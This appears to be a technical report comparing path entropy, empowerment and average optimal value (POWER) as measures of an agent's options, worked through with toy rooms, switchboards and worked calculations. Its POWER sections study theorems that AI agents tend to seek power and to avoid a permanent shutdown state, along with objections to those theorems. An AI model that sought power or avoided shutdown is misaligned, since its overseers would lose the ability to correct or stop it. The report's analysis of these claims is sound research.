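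The rule can also leave an agent stuck. Salge and colleagues warn that empowerment is not a value function, the quantity in reinforcement learning that adds up future rewards, so moving to states with higher scores need not maximise any total. An agent in a maze may stop at a cell that scores higher than its neighbours even though a cell with a much higher score lies farther away. In the lava world, random sampling helped a little, because errors in the estimates sometimes moved the agent out of such places.

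### The faulty switchboard, step by step

Noise rules out simple counting. On the faulty switchboard, the best input probabilities are not obvious in advance. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds them by repeatedly shifting probability towards actions with distinctive results. It begins with any probabilities p(a) for the buttons, provided that none is zero, and repeats three steps:

1. Work out how likely each lamp is overall, p(s) = Σ p(s|a) p(a), with the sum over buttons.
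2. For each button, calculate d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a)/p(s)], with the sum over lamps. This number is zero if pressing the button leaves the odds of the lamps where they already were, and grows as the button changes them.
3. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

The average of d(a), weighted by p(a), is the mutual information for the current probabilities. Karl and colleagues define empowerment as the maximum of this average.

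Suppose the agent starts by pressing button 1 with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Red and green then each light with probability 0.4, and blue and white each with probability 0.1. Button 1 lights red or green, so d(1) = log₂(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.32 bits. Button 3 lights blue or white, which are rare, so d(3) = log₂(0.5/0.1) ≈ 2.32 bits. Buttons 2 and 4 each light either a common lamp or a rare one, so d(2) = d(4) ≈ 1.32 bits. The multipliers for buttons 1 to 4 are therefore 1.25, 2.5, 5 and 2.5, which turn the probabilities into 0.875, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Dividing these by their sum, 1.875, completes the first round. The table continues the calculation (all figures computed here).

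| Round | Buttons 1, 2, 3, 4 | Red, green, blue, white | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.700, 0.100, 0.100, 0.100 | 0.400, 0.400, 0.100, 0.100 | 0.722 bits |
| 1 | 0.467, 0.133, 0.267, 0.133 | 0.300, 0.300, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.971 bits |
| 2 | 0.391, 0.137, 0.335, 0.137 | 0.264, 0.264, 0.236, 0.236 | 0.998 bits |
| Limit | 0.363, 0.137, 0.363, 0.137 | 0.250, 0.250, 0.250, 0.250 | 1 bit |

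The agent's empowerment is at most 1 bit, because four lamps have an entropy of at most 2 bits and 1 bit of uncertainty between two lamps remains whichever button the agent presses.

Other input distributions reach the same maximum. If the agent starts by pressing all four buttons equally often, every d(a) is already 1 bit, and the algorithm leaves the probabilities unchanged. Buttons 1 and 3 are also enough because, like alternate keys on the typewriter, they have no outcome in common. Choosing each half the time makes all four lamps equally likely and gives the full 1 bit. Buttons 2 and 4 work equally well. This is another reason not to treat the probabilities that achieve the capacity as a prediction of what the agent will do.

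The algorithm starts from non-zero probabilities because it updates them by multiplication, which would leave a zero at zero. If it started with all the probability on button 1, its estimate of empowerment would stay at 0 bits. It also needs a probability for each action sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost 10 million of ten steps.

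### Scoring the four rooms

In the four rooms, pressing every button equally often happens to achieve channel capacity, so the empowerment scores are the path entropies from the previous section minus the part due to noise (computed here).

| Room | Entropy of the outcome | Noise part | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable four-way switchboard | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Roulette room | 4 bits | 4 bits | 0 bits |
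| Faulty four-way switchboard | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Reliable two-way switch | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Under empowerment, the roulette room falls from first place to last, and adding pockets to the wheel would not raise its score. The reliable four-way switchboard scores higher than the faulty one, although path entropy did not distinguish the two. Empowerment also does not depend on the agent's habits, so an agent that always presses the first button has the same empowerment in each room as one that presses at random.

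The tie between the faulty switchboard and the two-way switch is less convincing. On the two-way switch, the agent can guarantee either outcome. On the faulty switchboard, it can rule out any lamp it wants to avoid, but it cannot guarantee a particular one. Whether these positions are equally good depends on what the agent might want, which does not affect the score.

### What a bit means to an agent that acts once

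In communication theory, capacity is the highest rate at which a sender can transmit information reliably over many uses of a channel. If the lamps of the faulty switchboard reset after each press, someone could send 1,000 bits without error in 1,000 presses. Noisier channels need codes that spread each message over many presses, so that errors in some presses do not matter.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state that the practical meaning of capacity concerns coding over repeated uses of a channel, in the limit of many uses. The agent in the rooms presses only once. In most other settings, too, an agent's first action changes its situation, so it cannot use the same channel again. A longer horizon doesn't supply the missing repetitions, because n-step empowerment treats the whole sequence of n actions as a single input. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that in deterministic worlds capacity reduces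 to an error-free count of distinguishable futures. That count means the same for one use as for many, so the lack of repetition is a problem only when there is noise.

Two invented switches show how much the problem can matter (computed here). The first has two buttons and two lamps, and each button lights its own lamp with probability 0.89 and the other lamp with probability 0.11. Its capacity is almost exactly half a bit. The second also has two buttons, but each lights its own lamp half the time and a shared third lamp the other half. Its capacity is also half a bit. An agent that has one press and wants a particular button's lamp gets it 89% of the time on the first switch and 50% on the second. If both buttons are equally likely, someone guessing the button from the lamp is right 89% of the time on the first and 75% on the second. Although the two switches are equally good for sending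 long messages, they differ clearly for an agent that acts once.

A defender of empowerment can reply that mutual information also has a meaning for a single use. It is the average number of bits by which seeing one outcome reduces uncertainty about the action that produced it. Klyubin and colleagues similarly describe the agent as "injecting" information into the world and recapturing it through its sensors. This reply is sound, and it makes half a bit meaningful for one press. But it does not justify reading the score as a number of options, because the switch with an 89% success rate and the one with a 50% success rate still get the same score.

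### Empowerment and causal entropic forces

In the 2014 paper, Salge, Glackin and Polani call Wissner-Gross and Freer's proposal "a very similar action principle" to empowerment, but with a different motivation. They appeal to evolution and psychology, while Wissner-Gross and Freer rely on the maximum entropy production principle, a hypothesis in thermodynamics which holds roughly that physical systems tend to produce entropy as fast as their constraints allow. Salge and his colleagues are more guarded in their introduction from the year before, where they point out that attempts to derive this hypothesis from basic physics had so far failed. If someone succeeded, they argue, causal entropic forces could act as a "simpler proto-empowerment" in systems with no mind or even life. Such systems would share some of empowerment's tendency to organise themselves, but in a less specific way, and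 without the boundary between an agent and its surroundings that empowerment requires.

Kiefer (2025), who is outside the group, describes empowerment in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* as a combination of variety and control. Empowerment is high when many observations are possible and there is little uncertainty about which one follows from an action. Path entropy measures variety but not control. Kiefer also reports that, in continuous systems, a generalised form of empowerment matches a "kicked" version of causal entropic forcing if the agent acts only at the first step. The match requires the agent to control the initial push, which heat supplies in Wissner-Gross and Freer's model. Without that change, the two measures can still disagree completely, as they do in the roulette room.

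## The case for average optimal value

Average optimal value measures options by what an agent could achieve with them, averaged over many possible goals. Turner and colleagues call their version POWER. The score makes sense even for an agent that acts only once, a case where empowerment, a capacity in bits, is hard to interpret.

### From goals to a score

A reward function R stands for a goal. It gives each state s a number R(s), which the agent collects at every step it spends there. The optimal value of a state is the most discounted reward that the agent can expect to collect from it:

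V*_R(s, γ) = max over policies of E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

An observer who doesn't know the goal needs a probability distribution D over reward functions. The paper's standard example draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Any other distribution is allowed if the rewards are bounded, which guarantees the average exists.

The plain average of V*_R over D has two faults as a measure of control. It includes R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, which no action can change. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because the weights on the rewards add up to 1/(1 − γ). Turner and colleagues therefore subtract the present reward and rescale the rest:

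POWER_D(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × (average over R drawn from D of [V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]).

At γ = 0.9, the remaining weights 0.9 + 0.81 + … add up to 9, and the factor in front is 1/9. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the rewards from the next step onwards, for an agent that acts optimally for each goal. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER. Its upper limit is the highest reward in the world, averaged over goals, which an agent attains if it can reach every state in one step and stay in any of them.

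The maximum is inside the average, so the agent knows its goal when it chooses a policy, even though the observer does not. If the agent had to choose a policy before learning its goal, every policy would have an expected reward of ½ per step under independent uniform rewards, and all situations would score the same (computed here).

When rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, many scores come from one formula. The probability that n draws all fall below x is xⁿ, so the highest draw averages n/(n + 1), which is ½ for one draw, ⅔ for two and ⅘ for four.

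In the ferry example from the first section, a traveller on the mainland stays there whatever the goal if there is no ferry, and the POWER of the mainland is ½. If the ferry always sails, the traveller can settle in whichever place has the higher reward, and the POWER is ⅔. Turner and colleagues get the same two figures for equivalent states in their own example. Another of their cases corresponds to an island where visitors must leave on the next boat. The traveller can then be on the island only every other step, and the POWER of the mainland is (⅔ + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

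At γ = 0.9, a ferry that turns back one time in ten lowers POWER only from 0.667 to 0.665 (computed here). When the island is better, the traveller keeps boarding until a crossing succeeds, and the failures shift only 1.1% of the weight back to the mainland. Because the best policy responds to each failure, POWER is a closed-loop measure, unlike most calculations of empowerment.

Turner and colleagues consider using a discount rate instead of a fixed horizon an advantage over empowerment. As γ approaches 0, only the next step matters, and the unreliable ferry gives a POWER of 0.65 (computed here). When γ is close to 1, mistakes the agent can reverse matter very little. If two states can each reach the other with certainty in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of the rewards, which is 0.01 for γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1.

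### How often the agent visits each state

A policy's visit distribution gives the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted. The table shows the distributions available to a traveller who starts on the mainland, with a reliable ferry and γ = 0.9 (computed for this report).

| Policy | Visits to the mainland | Visits to the island |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 10 | 0 |
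| Cross once, then wait | 1 | 9 |
| Board at every step | 5.26 | 4.74 |

To find a policy's value, multiply its visits to each state by that state's reward and add the results. If the reward is 0.2 on the mainland and 0.6 on the island, the three policies have values of 2, 5.6 and about 3.9. The rewards are used only in this step, so the visit distributions describe what the agent can do whatever its goal. Turner and colleagues treat the set of visit distributions available from a state as the agent's options there.

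Boarding at every step never adds to POWER. Its visits are a mixture of the other two rows, about 47% of "always wait" and 53% of "cross once, then wait". Its value is therefore always between theirs, and it can never be the only best policy. Turner and colleagues call such a visit distribution dominated, and prove that ignoring all dominated distributions leaves the optimal value unchanged for every reward function. Path entropy, by contrast, increases with every crossing made by a traveller who shuttles back and forth at random. Boarding at every step does add to POWER if visitors must leave the island on the next boat, because it is then the best policy whenever the island has the higher reward.

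### Scoring the four rooms

The outcome in each room is permanent, so the agent collects the same reward at every later step. γ therefore cancels out, and POWER is the average, over goals, of the outcome's reward when the agent presses the best button for each goal. The scores below, computed for this report, assume independent uniform rewards for the outcomes.

| Room | What the best button gives | POWER |
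|---|---|---|
| Reliable four-way switchboard | The highest of 4 rewards | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Roulette room | The average of 16 rewards | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Faulty four-way switchboard | The average of the two lamps that the best button can light | (2/3 + 2/3)/2 = 2/3 |
| Reliable two-way switch | The highest of 2 rewards | 2/3 |

Each button on the faulty switchboard lights one of red and blue half the time and one of green and white the other half, and the four buttons cover all four combinations. The best button therefore combines the better of red and blue with the better of green and white. For example, if red is worth 0.9, green 0.2, blue 0.4 and white 0.7, the best is button 4, which lights white or red and is worth 0.8 on average. The better of two uniform draws averages ⅔, so the best button's value also averages ⅔.

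Average optimal value puts the rooms in the same order as empowerment, including the tie between the faulty switchboard and the two-way switch. The faulty switchboard has more lamps that might be worth lighting, but the agent is less likely to get the one it wants, and these two effects cancel whenever the rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, uniform or not. The roulette room scores ½, the average reward of an agent with no influence, which is the lowest possible score here.

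Empowerment and POWER do not always agree. One switch lights the chosen lamp 89% of the time, and another lights it half the time and a shared third lamp otherwise. Both have an empowerment of half a bit, but the POWER of the first is 0.89 × ⅔ + 0.11 × ⅓ = 0.63, and that of the second is ½ × ⅔ + ½ × ½ ≈ 0.58 (computed here).

### What "most" means

POWER depends on the reward distribution. If a distribution gives reward only at a dead end, that state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for comparisons that hold for most reward distributions.

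Suppose an agent in place A can never leave, while an agent in place B can stay or move freely between B and C. The POWER of A is its reward, and the POWER of B is the higher of the rewards of B and C. The table shows every way to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three places (computed here).

| Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | POWER of A | POWER of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
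| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

B has more POWER in four of the six rows. Each row is a permutation of the same rewards, and "most" means a majority of these permutations. Whenever A has more POWER, swapping the rewards of A and B produces a permutation in which B has more. Each swap produces a different permutation, so B has more POWER in at least as many permutations as A does. The same reasoning applies to other sets of rewards.

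The general theorem replaces this swap with a relabelling of states. Suppose that, after exchanging the names of some pairs of states, every undominated visit distribution available from state s′ is also available from state s. Then for any discount rate and any bounded reward distribution, at least as many permutations of the reward distribution give s more POWER than s′ as give s′ more POWER than s. If s also has an undominated visit distribution with no counterpart from s′, the same statement with s and s′ exchanged is false. When all rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, permuting them leaves the reward distribution unchanged, so s has at least as much POWER as s′.

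The theorem applies only where such a relabelling exists. Among the four rooms, it ranks only one of the six pairs, placing the reliable four-way switchboard above the two-way switch (worked out here). No relabelling turns a button that always lights its own lamp into one that lights either of two lamps.

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a similar test but lets agents randomise their choices. An agent at the reliable four-way switchboard can then imitate the faulty switchboard by tossing a coin between neighbouring buttons, so the test ranks that pair too, but the other four pairs remain unranked.

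Even when one state has more POWER than another, moving there may not be optimal for most goals. In an example from Turner and colleagues, with independent uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, going north leads to a state with a POWER of ¾ and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of ⅔. But going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions and is a detour for the rest. POWER depends on the size of an agent's gains as well as their frequency, so large gains for a few goals can outweigh small losses for many.

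### What the measure takes for granted

POWER assumes an agent that always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that, oddly, anyone who buys a lottery ticket then has the power to win, since some policy picks the winning number. They also describe a choice between two states, each with an astronomical number of actions. The left state leads to two places, with half of the actions going to each. The right state leads to three other places. One action leads to the first, one to the second, and all the others to the third. The right state has more POWER for most reward distributions because it leads to more places, but an agent that explores at random would almost certainly never find the first two.

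They therefore suggest a variant that replaces the best policy for each goal with the policy the agent would follow. From the starting state, with independent uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, the variant equals ½ for an agent that acts at random, ¾ for one that has found three of the five places, and ⅚ for one that knows all five (computed here from their formulas). The variant describes real agents better, but it requires a model of what the agent knows, which POWER does not.

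Later work further relaxes the assumption that agents are optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli consider agents ranging from optimal to random, including some that learn from their environment. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) reports that a wide range of decision-making procedures tend to seek power, and that the tendency becomes more common as the power at stake increases.

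POWER also assumes a finite world in which the agent always knows the current state. In the previous section's example, two rooms have the same two lamps but opposite wiring. Each room has a POWER of ⅔, but an agent that can't tell them apart can expect only ½, because each button is equally likely to light either lamp (computed here). Turner and colleagues acknowledge that agents can only partially observe most real tasks and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to carry over, but say that the theorems do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

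The choice of reward distribution is harder to avoid. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose, unless one assumes more about how those goals arise. His proof compares two situations, shown here with four outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets one of the other three at random. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to ½, which leaves ⅙ for each of the others. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome has an expected reward of 1 in the first situation and ⅚ in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome has an expected reward of ⅓ in the first and ½ in the second. With independent uniform rewards, both situations have a POWER of 0.6 (computed here). This tie depends on the distribution, and someone who expected agents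 to be satisfied by fewer outcomes would prefer the second situation.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) questions whether we can learn anything about a real agent by counting permutations. An agent pursues its own values, and the number of other ways to arrange them does not affect its choices. Thorstad's example is a person who rates helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but this does not mean the person came close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes multiplies the permutations that favour crime without making the person more likely to commit one.

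Turner and colleagues accept part of Thorstad's objection. They note that some permutations are more likely than others to arise in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. The objection is a strong argument against using "most" to predict behaviour, but it does not affect POWER as a measure of how useful a situation would be across a stated distribution of goals.

Another of his objections does affect the measure itself. Turner and colleagues' main example includes a permanent shutdown state, which most permutations make unattractive because it offers only one option. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. The theorem then implies that most permutations favour entering Dreamland. Thorstad argues that if this is right, designers can avoid the danger by telling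 agents about Dreamland. But if the agent would value all the sheep-counting states alike, then the number of reachable states was never good evidence that it would avoid shutdown.

POWER can depend heavily on whether the rewards of different states are independent. A Dreamland of 99 states, in which the agent can stay put or move anywhere at each step, has a POWER of 99/100 if the rewards are independent and uniform. If a single uniform draw sets the reward for all 99 states, its POWER is ½, the same as that of a single dead end (both values computed here).

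## Should randomness the agent cannot control count?

The roulette room has 16 possible outcomes, and the agent influences none of them. Whether the room is rich or poor in options depends on how a measure treats randomness the agent cannot control. An identity shows exactly where path entropy and empowerment differ on this.

### Splitting an outcome's uncertainty

Suppose the agent chooses among its actions with some fixed probabilities p(a). Each outcome y then has an overall probability p(y) = Σ p(a) p(y|a), and for any action a that can lead to y,

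log₂ [1/p(y)] = log₂ [p(y|a)/p(y)] + log₂ [1/p(y|a)].

The left side is the surprise of the outcome, in bits, for someone who doesn't know which action the agent took. The last term is the surprise that remains for someone who does know. Averaging over all pairs of action and outcome, with weights p(a) p(y|a), turns this into the identity from the first section,

H(Y) = I(A;Y) + H(Y|A),

with the controlled part first and the noise part second. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, use the same split to define empowerment. When the wheel stops at a pocket, the surprise is 4 bits and knowing the button removes none of it. When a lamp lights on the reliable four-way switchboard, the surprise is 2 bits and knowing the button removes all of it.

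The derivation works for any fixed p(a), and for whole paths as well as single outcomes, but both sides must use the same p(a). If the agent presses button 1 of the faulty switchboard with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1, the lamp's entropy is 1.72 bits, of which the agent controls 0.72 and 1 is noise (computed here). Empowerment is still 1 bit, because it uses the probabilities that maximise the controlled part. Subtracting the noise from path entropy therefore gives empowerment only if the default behaviour achieves capacity, as it does in the four rooms. The subtraction doesn't give empowerment on the panel with 99 red buttons and one blue button, where there is no noise but random pressing falls far short of capacity.

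The table compares the room scores from the last three sections. Path entropy assumes that the agent presses all buttons equally often, and POWER assumes independent uniform rewards.

| Room | Path entropy | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable four-way switchboard | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.8 |
| Roulette room | 4 bits | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| Faulty four-way switchboard | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.67 |
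| Reliable two-way switch | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.67 |

The roulette room has the highest path entropy but the lowest empowerment and POWER. A wheel with 1,024 pockets would raise the room's path entropy to 10 bits but leave its empowerment at 0 and its POWER at ½.

The agent in the roulette room has to accept the wheel, but the measures also differ when it can refuse. Suppose a room has two buttons, one that lights a lamp and one that spins the 16-pocket wheel (all figures computed here). If the agent presses at random, path entropy is 3 bits, with 1 bit from the choice of button and 2 from the wheel, which adds 4 bits half the time. Empowerment is 1 bit however many pockets the wheel has, because the outcome always reveals which button the agent pressed. POWER is about 0.63, slightly below the ⅔ of a switch with two lamps, because the wheel's expected reward is the average of 16 rewards, which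 is seldom far from ½.

### When noise stands in for choice

Wissner-Gross and Freer have a better case than the roulette room example suggests. In their simulations, the heat reservoir jolts only the parts of the system that the causal entropic force also pushes. In the cart-and-pole system, that part is the cart, so a series of pushes on the cart could produce any future that the jolts can. On this reading, the noise stands in for actions the system might take, and path entropy does count options.

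The identity supports this reading. Let A be the sequence of jolts, rounded to a finite number of sizes so that the entropies stay finite. The starting state and the jolts determine the path exactly, so H(path|A) is zero and all of the path entropy is controlled. Path entropy differs from empowerment because it covers the whole path and takes the jolts from a fixed bell curve, whereas empowerment uses the best distribution.

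But if the path also reveals every jolt, the controlled part is the entropy of the jolts, which is the same in every state. This argument, worked out for this report, reaches Kappen's result by another route. Treating noise as action therefore answers the objection about the wheel but leaves path entropy open to the objection about zero force. The controlled part varies between states only where several jolts lead to the same path, or where the number of possible moves differs between states, as in the corridor whose end cells have only one exit.

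The defence also depends on how Wissner-Gross and Freer set up their simulations. They introduce the reservoir as a "simple means for introducing nondeterminism". Their definition covers any open system and does not require randomness to enter where the force does.

The corridor shows what goes wrong when noise enters elsewhere. In this example, cell 1, at the left end, has a wheel with four equally likely results that spins whenever the walker takes a step from that cell. The walker can't influence the result, but the record of the path includes it, so each step from cell 1 adds 2 bits to the path entropy. The table covers two steps. Its noise column shows the wheel's contribution, and its last column shows a measure explained below. All figures were computed for this report.

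| Starting cell | Path entropy without the wheel | Path entropy with the wheel | Noise from the wheel | "Kicked" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without the wheel, the causal entropic force pushes the walker to the middle. With the wheel, it pushes the walker left from every cell, into a corner with a single exit. Subtracting the noise column restores the original scores, but only because the calculation attributes the left-or-right draws to the walker and the wheel to the world. Path entropy doesn't separate the two kinds of randomness, which is also why it can apply to a system with no agent.

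### Keeping only what a push can change

Tiomkin, Nemenman and their co-authors build the assignment in. Their generalised empowerment has an action period, a gap and an observation period. The agent acts for Tₐ steps, a gap of ΔT steps follows, and then the measure records the states up to step Tₑ:

C = max I(recorded states; actions), over all probabilities of the action sequence.

In ordinary empowerment, the agent acts at every step and the record contains only the final state. If the agent acts once and the record contains a single state a very long time later, the score is closely related to a Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which a small disturbance to a system grows. Tiomkin and colleagues call their version a control Lyapunov exponent because it includes only disturbances that the agent can cause.

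The setting Tₐ = 1 and ΔT = 0 gives "kicked" causal entropic forcing. The agent chooses the first push, the system then runs by itself, and the record contains the whole path that follows. This excludes variety that the push did not cause. The last column of the corridor table applies this setting to a walker that chooses its first move and then wanders at random. The wheel no longer affects the result, because a spin adds no information about the first move beyond what the path already provides.

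However, the kicked score has its own weakness, because it also treats the agent's later choices as noise. Cells 2 and 3 both score 1 bit, although one of the two first moves from cell 2 leads to a dead end. Wissner-Gross and Freer described a force that steers towards states with many long-term futures. The kicked version instead rewards what Tiomkin and colleagues call susceptibility, meaning how much a push now changes what happens later.

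Their calculations assume weak pushes, for which a system's response is nearly linear. Generalised empowerment then becomes the capacity of a channel with Gaussian noise. In bits,

C = ½ Σ log₂(1 + ρᵢσᵢ),

where the sum runs over the independent directions in which a push can move the system, σᵢ is the share of the agent's limited power that goes into direction i, and ρᵢ (rho) measures how strongly the recorded states respond to it. The best division of power favours the most responsive directions.

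In this setting, noise can be hard to subtract without losing the signal as well. Tiomkin and colleagues observe that random jolts to the system pass through the same amplification as the agent's pushes, and that comparing states therefore requires some noise in the observation too. A one-dimensional case shows why (worked out here). Suppose a push of variance P and a jolt of variance N arrive together, the system multiplies both by g, and the agent reads the result with a sensor error of variance M. The capacity is

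½ log₂[1 + g²P/(g²N + M)].

With a perfect sensor, M is zero and g cancels, so every state scores the same however sensitive it is. For P = 3 and N = 1, that score is 1 bit. If M is 1 instead, a state with g = 1 scores 0.66 bits and one with g = 10 scores 0.99. The agent prefers sensitive states only because its sensor is imperfect. The equal scores with a perfect sensor resemble Kappen's result, except that this calculation removes the noise instead of counting it.

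### Noise that varies from place to place

Kappen's argument and the one-dimensional case both assume equal noise everywhere. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani let the noise depend on the state. They computed empowerment for continuous systems from the covariance between an agent's actuators and its sensors. Agents that maximised this score avoided collisions with other agents, although the score had no term for collisions. In the subtitle, they describe the result as a motivation for avoiding "unpredictable agents".

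The formula for a Gaussian channel suggests why. An agent whose pushes have variance 3 has a capacity of 1 bit where the noise has variance 1, but only half a bit where an erratic neighbour raises the noise to variance 3, so an agent maximizing empowerment keeps away. An agent maximizing path entropy is drawn to the same neighbour. If its default behaviour is a random push of variance 3, the entropy of its next position is ½ log₂(6/4) ≈ 0.29 bits higher near the neighbour, because the noise part rises by 0.79 bits while the controlled part falls by 0.5 (both comparisons computed here).

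When the noise varies from place to place, the slope of path entropy can point towards the places where the agent has least control. It is hard to see this as a preference for keeping options open.

The problem can also return by accident when a program estimates empowerment. Counting the places that random action sequences reach, as in the lava-world experiment, works in a deterministic world because different results must come from different actions. In the roulette room, 1,000 random presses would almost certainly land in all 16 pockets, so this method would give 4 bits instead of 0 (computed here). Any method that measures only how widely the futures spread, and ignores which action led to which future, estimates the outcome entropy, not the part the agent controls.

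### Setting a price on noise

The maximum occupancy principle lets noise count more or less, depending on β, the weight on the uncertainty of the next state. In each of the four rooms, every button is equally noisy. If α, the weight on the agent's own actions, is 1, the score for one press is therefore the logarithm of the number of buttons plus β times the noise part (computed here).

| Room | β = 1 | β = 0 | β = −¼ | β = −1 |
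|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable four-way switchboard | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Roulette room | 6 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Faulty four-way switchboard | 3 | 2 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Reliable two-way switch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any positive β ranks the roulette room first. At β = 0 the wheel adds nothing to the score, but the room still ties with both four-way switchboards because the agent gets credit for varying its button presses even when they have no effect. The roulette room falls below the two-way switch only if β is less than −¼.

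Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues mention that a negative β would approximate empowerment. The column for β = −1 matches the empowerment scores in three rooms but not in the roulette room, where it gives −2 bits instead of 0. The scores differ because this one subtracts the noise from the entropy of the actions, while empowerment subtracts it from the entropy of the outcome. They agree only when the two entropies are equal. In the roulette room, the actions have 2 bits of entropy and the outcome has 4.

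They also tested how a positive β affects behaviour over time. Their agent lived in a grid of four rooms, each with food in a corner, and had to eat to keep moving. In one room, every action sent the agent to a random neighbouring cell. This is a version of the "noisy TV" problem, in which a curious agent keeps watching a screen of random pictures because the pictures keep surprising it. The agent spent more time in the noisy room as β increased, and less as the discount rate γ approached 1. A far-sighted agent avoided getting stuck there because it could not reliably reach food from that room.

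Foresight steers the agent away from noise only if the noise leaves it worse off later. With α = β = 1, the roulette room is worth 6 bits once and nothing afterwards, while a place that offers two reliable actions at every step for ever is worth 1/(1 − γ) bits, so the agent prefers the second if γ is above 5/6. But if the agent could spin the wheel at every step for ever, the roulette room would be worth 6 bits per step against 1, and the agent would stay there whatever the value of γ (both cases computed here).

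Some uncontrolled variety may deserve credit anyway. In another experiment by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, a pet moves at random inside a fence that the agent can open or close. At β = 0 the fence is open about half the time, and the pet mostly stays in the part of the arena where it began. At β = 1 the agent almost always leaves the fence open. The pet's movements are noise to the agent, but they are also the pet's own options. This is the best reason to give noise a positive weight, but it applies only when the noise comes from something whose freedom matters, and the same β would also make the agent open the fence for a leaf blowing in the wind.

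Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also cite evidence that people sometimes prefer a noisy TV. This evidence supports a positive β as a description of human curiosity, but it doesn't show that someone watching a noisy TV has more options than someone who can change the channel.

### One template, different constraints

Kiefer argues that these objectives are all forms of constrained entropy maximisation. Empowerment is the clearest case. It equals the entropy of observations minus the part due to noise, H(O) − H(O|A), or equivalently the entropy of actions minus the uncertainty about them that remains once the observations are known, H(A) − H(A|O). In the roulette room, the first formula gives 4 − 4 and the second gives 2 − 2, so both are zero. Under either formula, variety counts only if actions and observations are reliably related.

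In Kiefer's account, active inference has the same form, with the agent's preferences as an additional constraint. Active inference is a theory in which agents act so that their observations fit a model of what they expect or prefer to observe. Without the preferences, such an agent maximises the information its observations provide about the states of the world. The maximum occupancy principle seems to be the exception, since it rewards entropy with no explicit constraint.

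Kiefer thinks the path entropy principle has a hidden controllability constraint. Agents that follow the principle avoid death because the models represent death as a state that never changes. Physically, a dying body breaks down and mixes with its surroundings, which raises entropy, so an agent that seeks only entropy should be attracted to death. With α = β = 1, an agent with four reliable actions gains 2 bits per step, while a decaying body that passes at random through eight arrangements would gain 3 (computed here). According to Kiefer, the simulations prevent this by dividing the world in advance into the agent's actions and everything else. He regards that division as a version of the controllability constraint that empowerment states openly.

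At β = 0, the default in most of the experiments, the decaying body earns no reward because a corpse has no actions to vary. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues could therefore reply that their usual agent avoids this problem. But it does so because β = 0 counts only the variability of the agent's own actions, so they would be conceding Kiefer's point. He also says that a negative β departs from the spirit of the principle.

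The shared template does not settle whether noise should count, because that depends on the constraint, which differs between measures. The template does make it easier to see where they differ. Empowerment requires the whole outcome to depend on the actions, while path entropy has no such constraint. Average optimal value does not fit the template, because it averages rewards and has no entropy term.

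### Where empowerment discounts too much

A measure that leaves out noise can also leave out control. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and shows the agent the result. The agent can then turn the coin over or leave it, after which the face is permanent. Intuitively, the agent decides the final face.

Ordinary empowerment is zero in this situation. It is open-loop, so it treats "turn" and "leave" as plans fixed before the toss. Either plan ends with heads half the time, so the final face gives no information about the plan. POWER is closed-loop, so it lets the agent choose after seeing the toss. If only the final face carries a reward, POWER is ⅔, the same as for a reliable two-way switch, because an agent that prefers heads can turn the coin over when it shows tails.

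Capacity can also depend on the coin if the input is the agent's choice of policy instead of action. The agent has four policies here: always leave, always turn, end on heads and end on tails. If it uses the last two equally often, the final face identifies the policy, so the closed-loop capacity is 1 bit (computed here). For the traveller who starts on the mainland with two steps to go, plans fixed in advance reach the island with probabilities from 0 to 0.9, which gives a capacity of 0.76 bits. Policies that try again after a failed crossing raise the highest probability to 0.99 and the capacity to 0.96 bits (also computed here).

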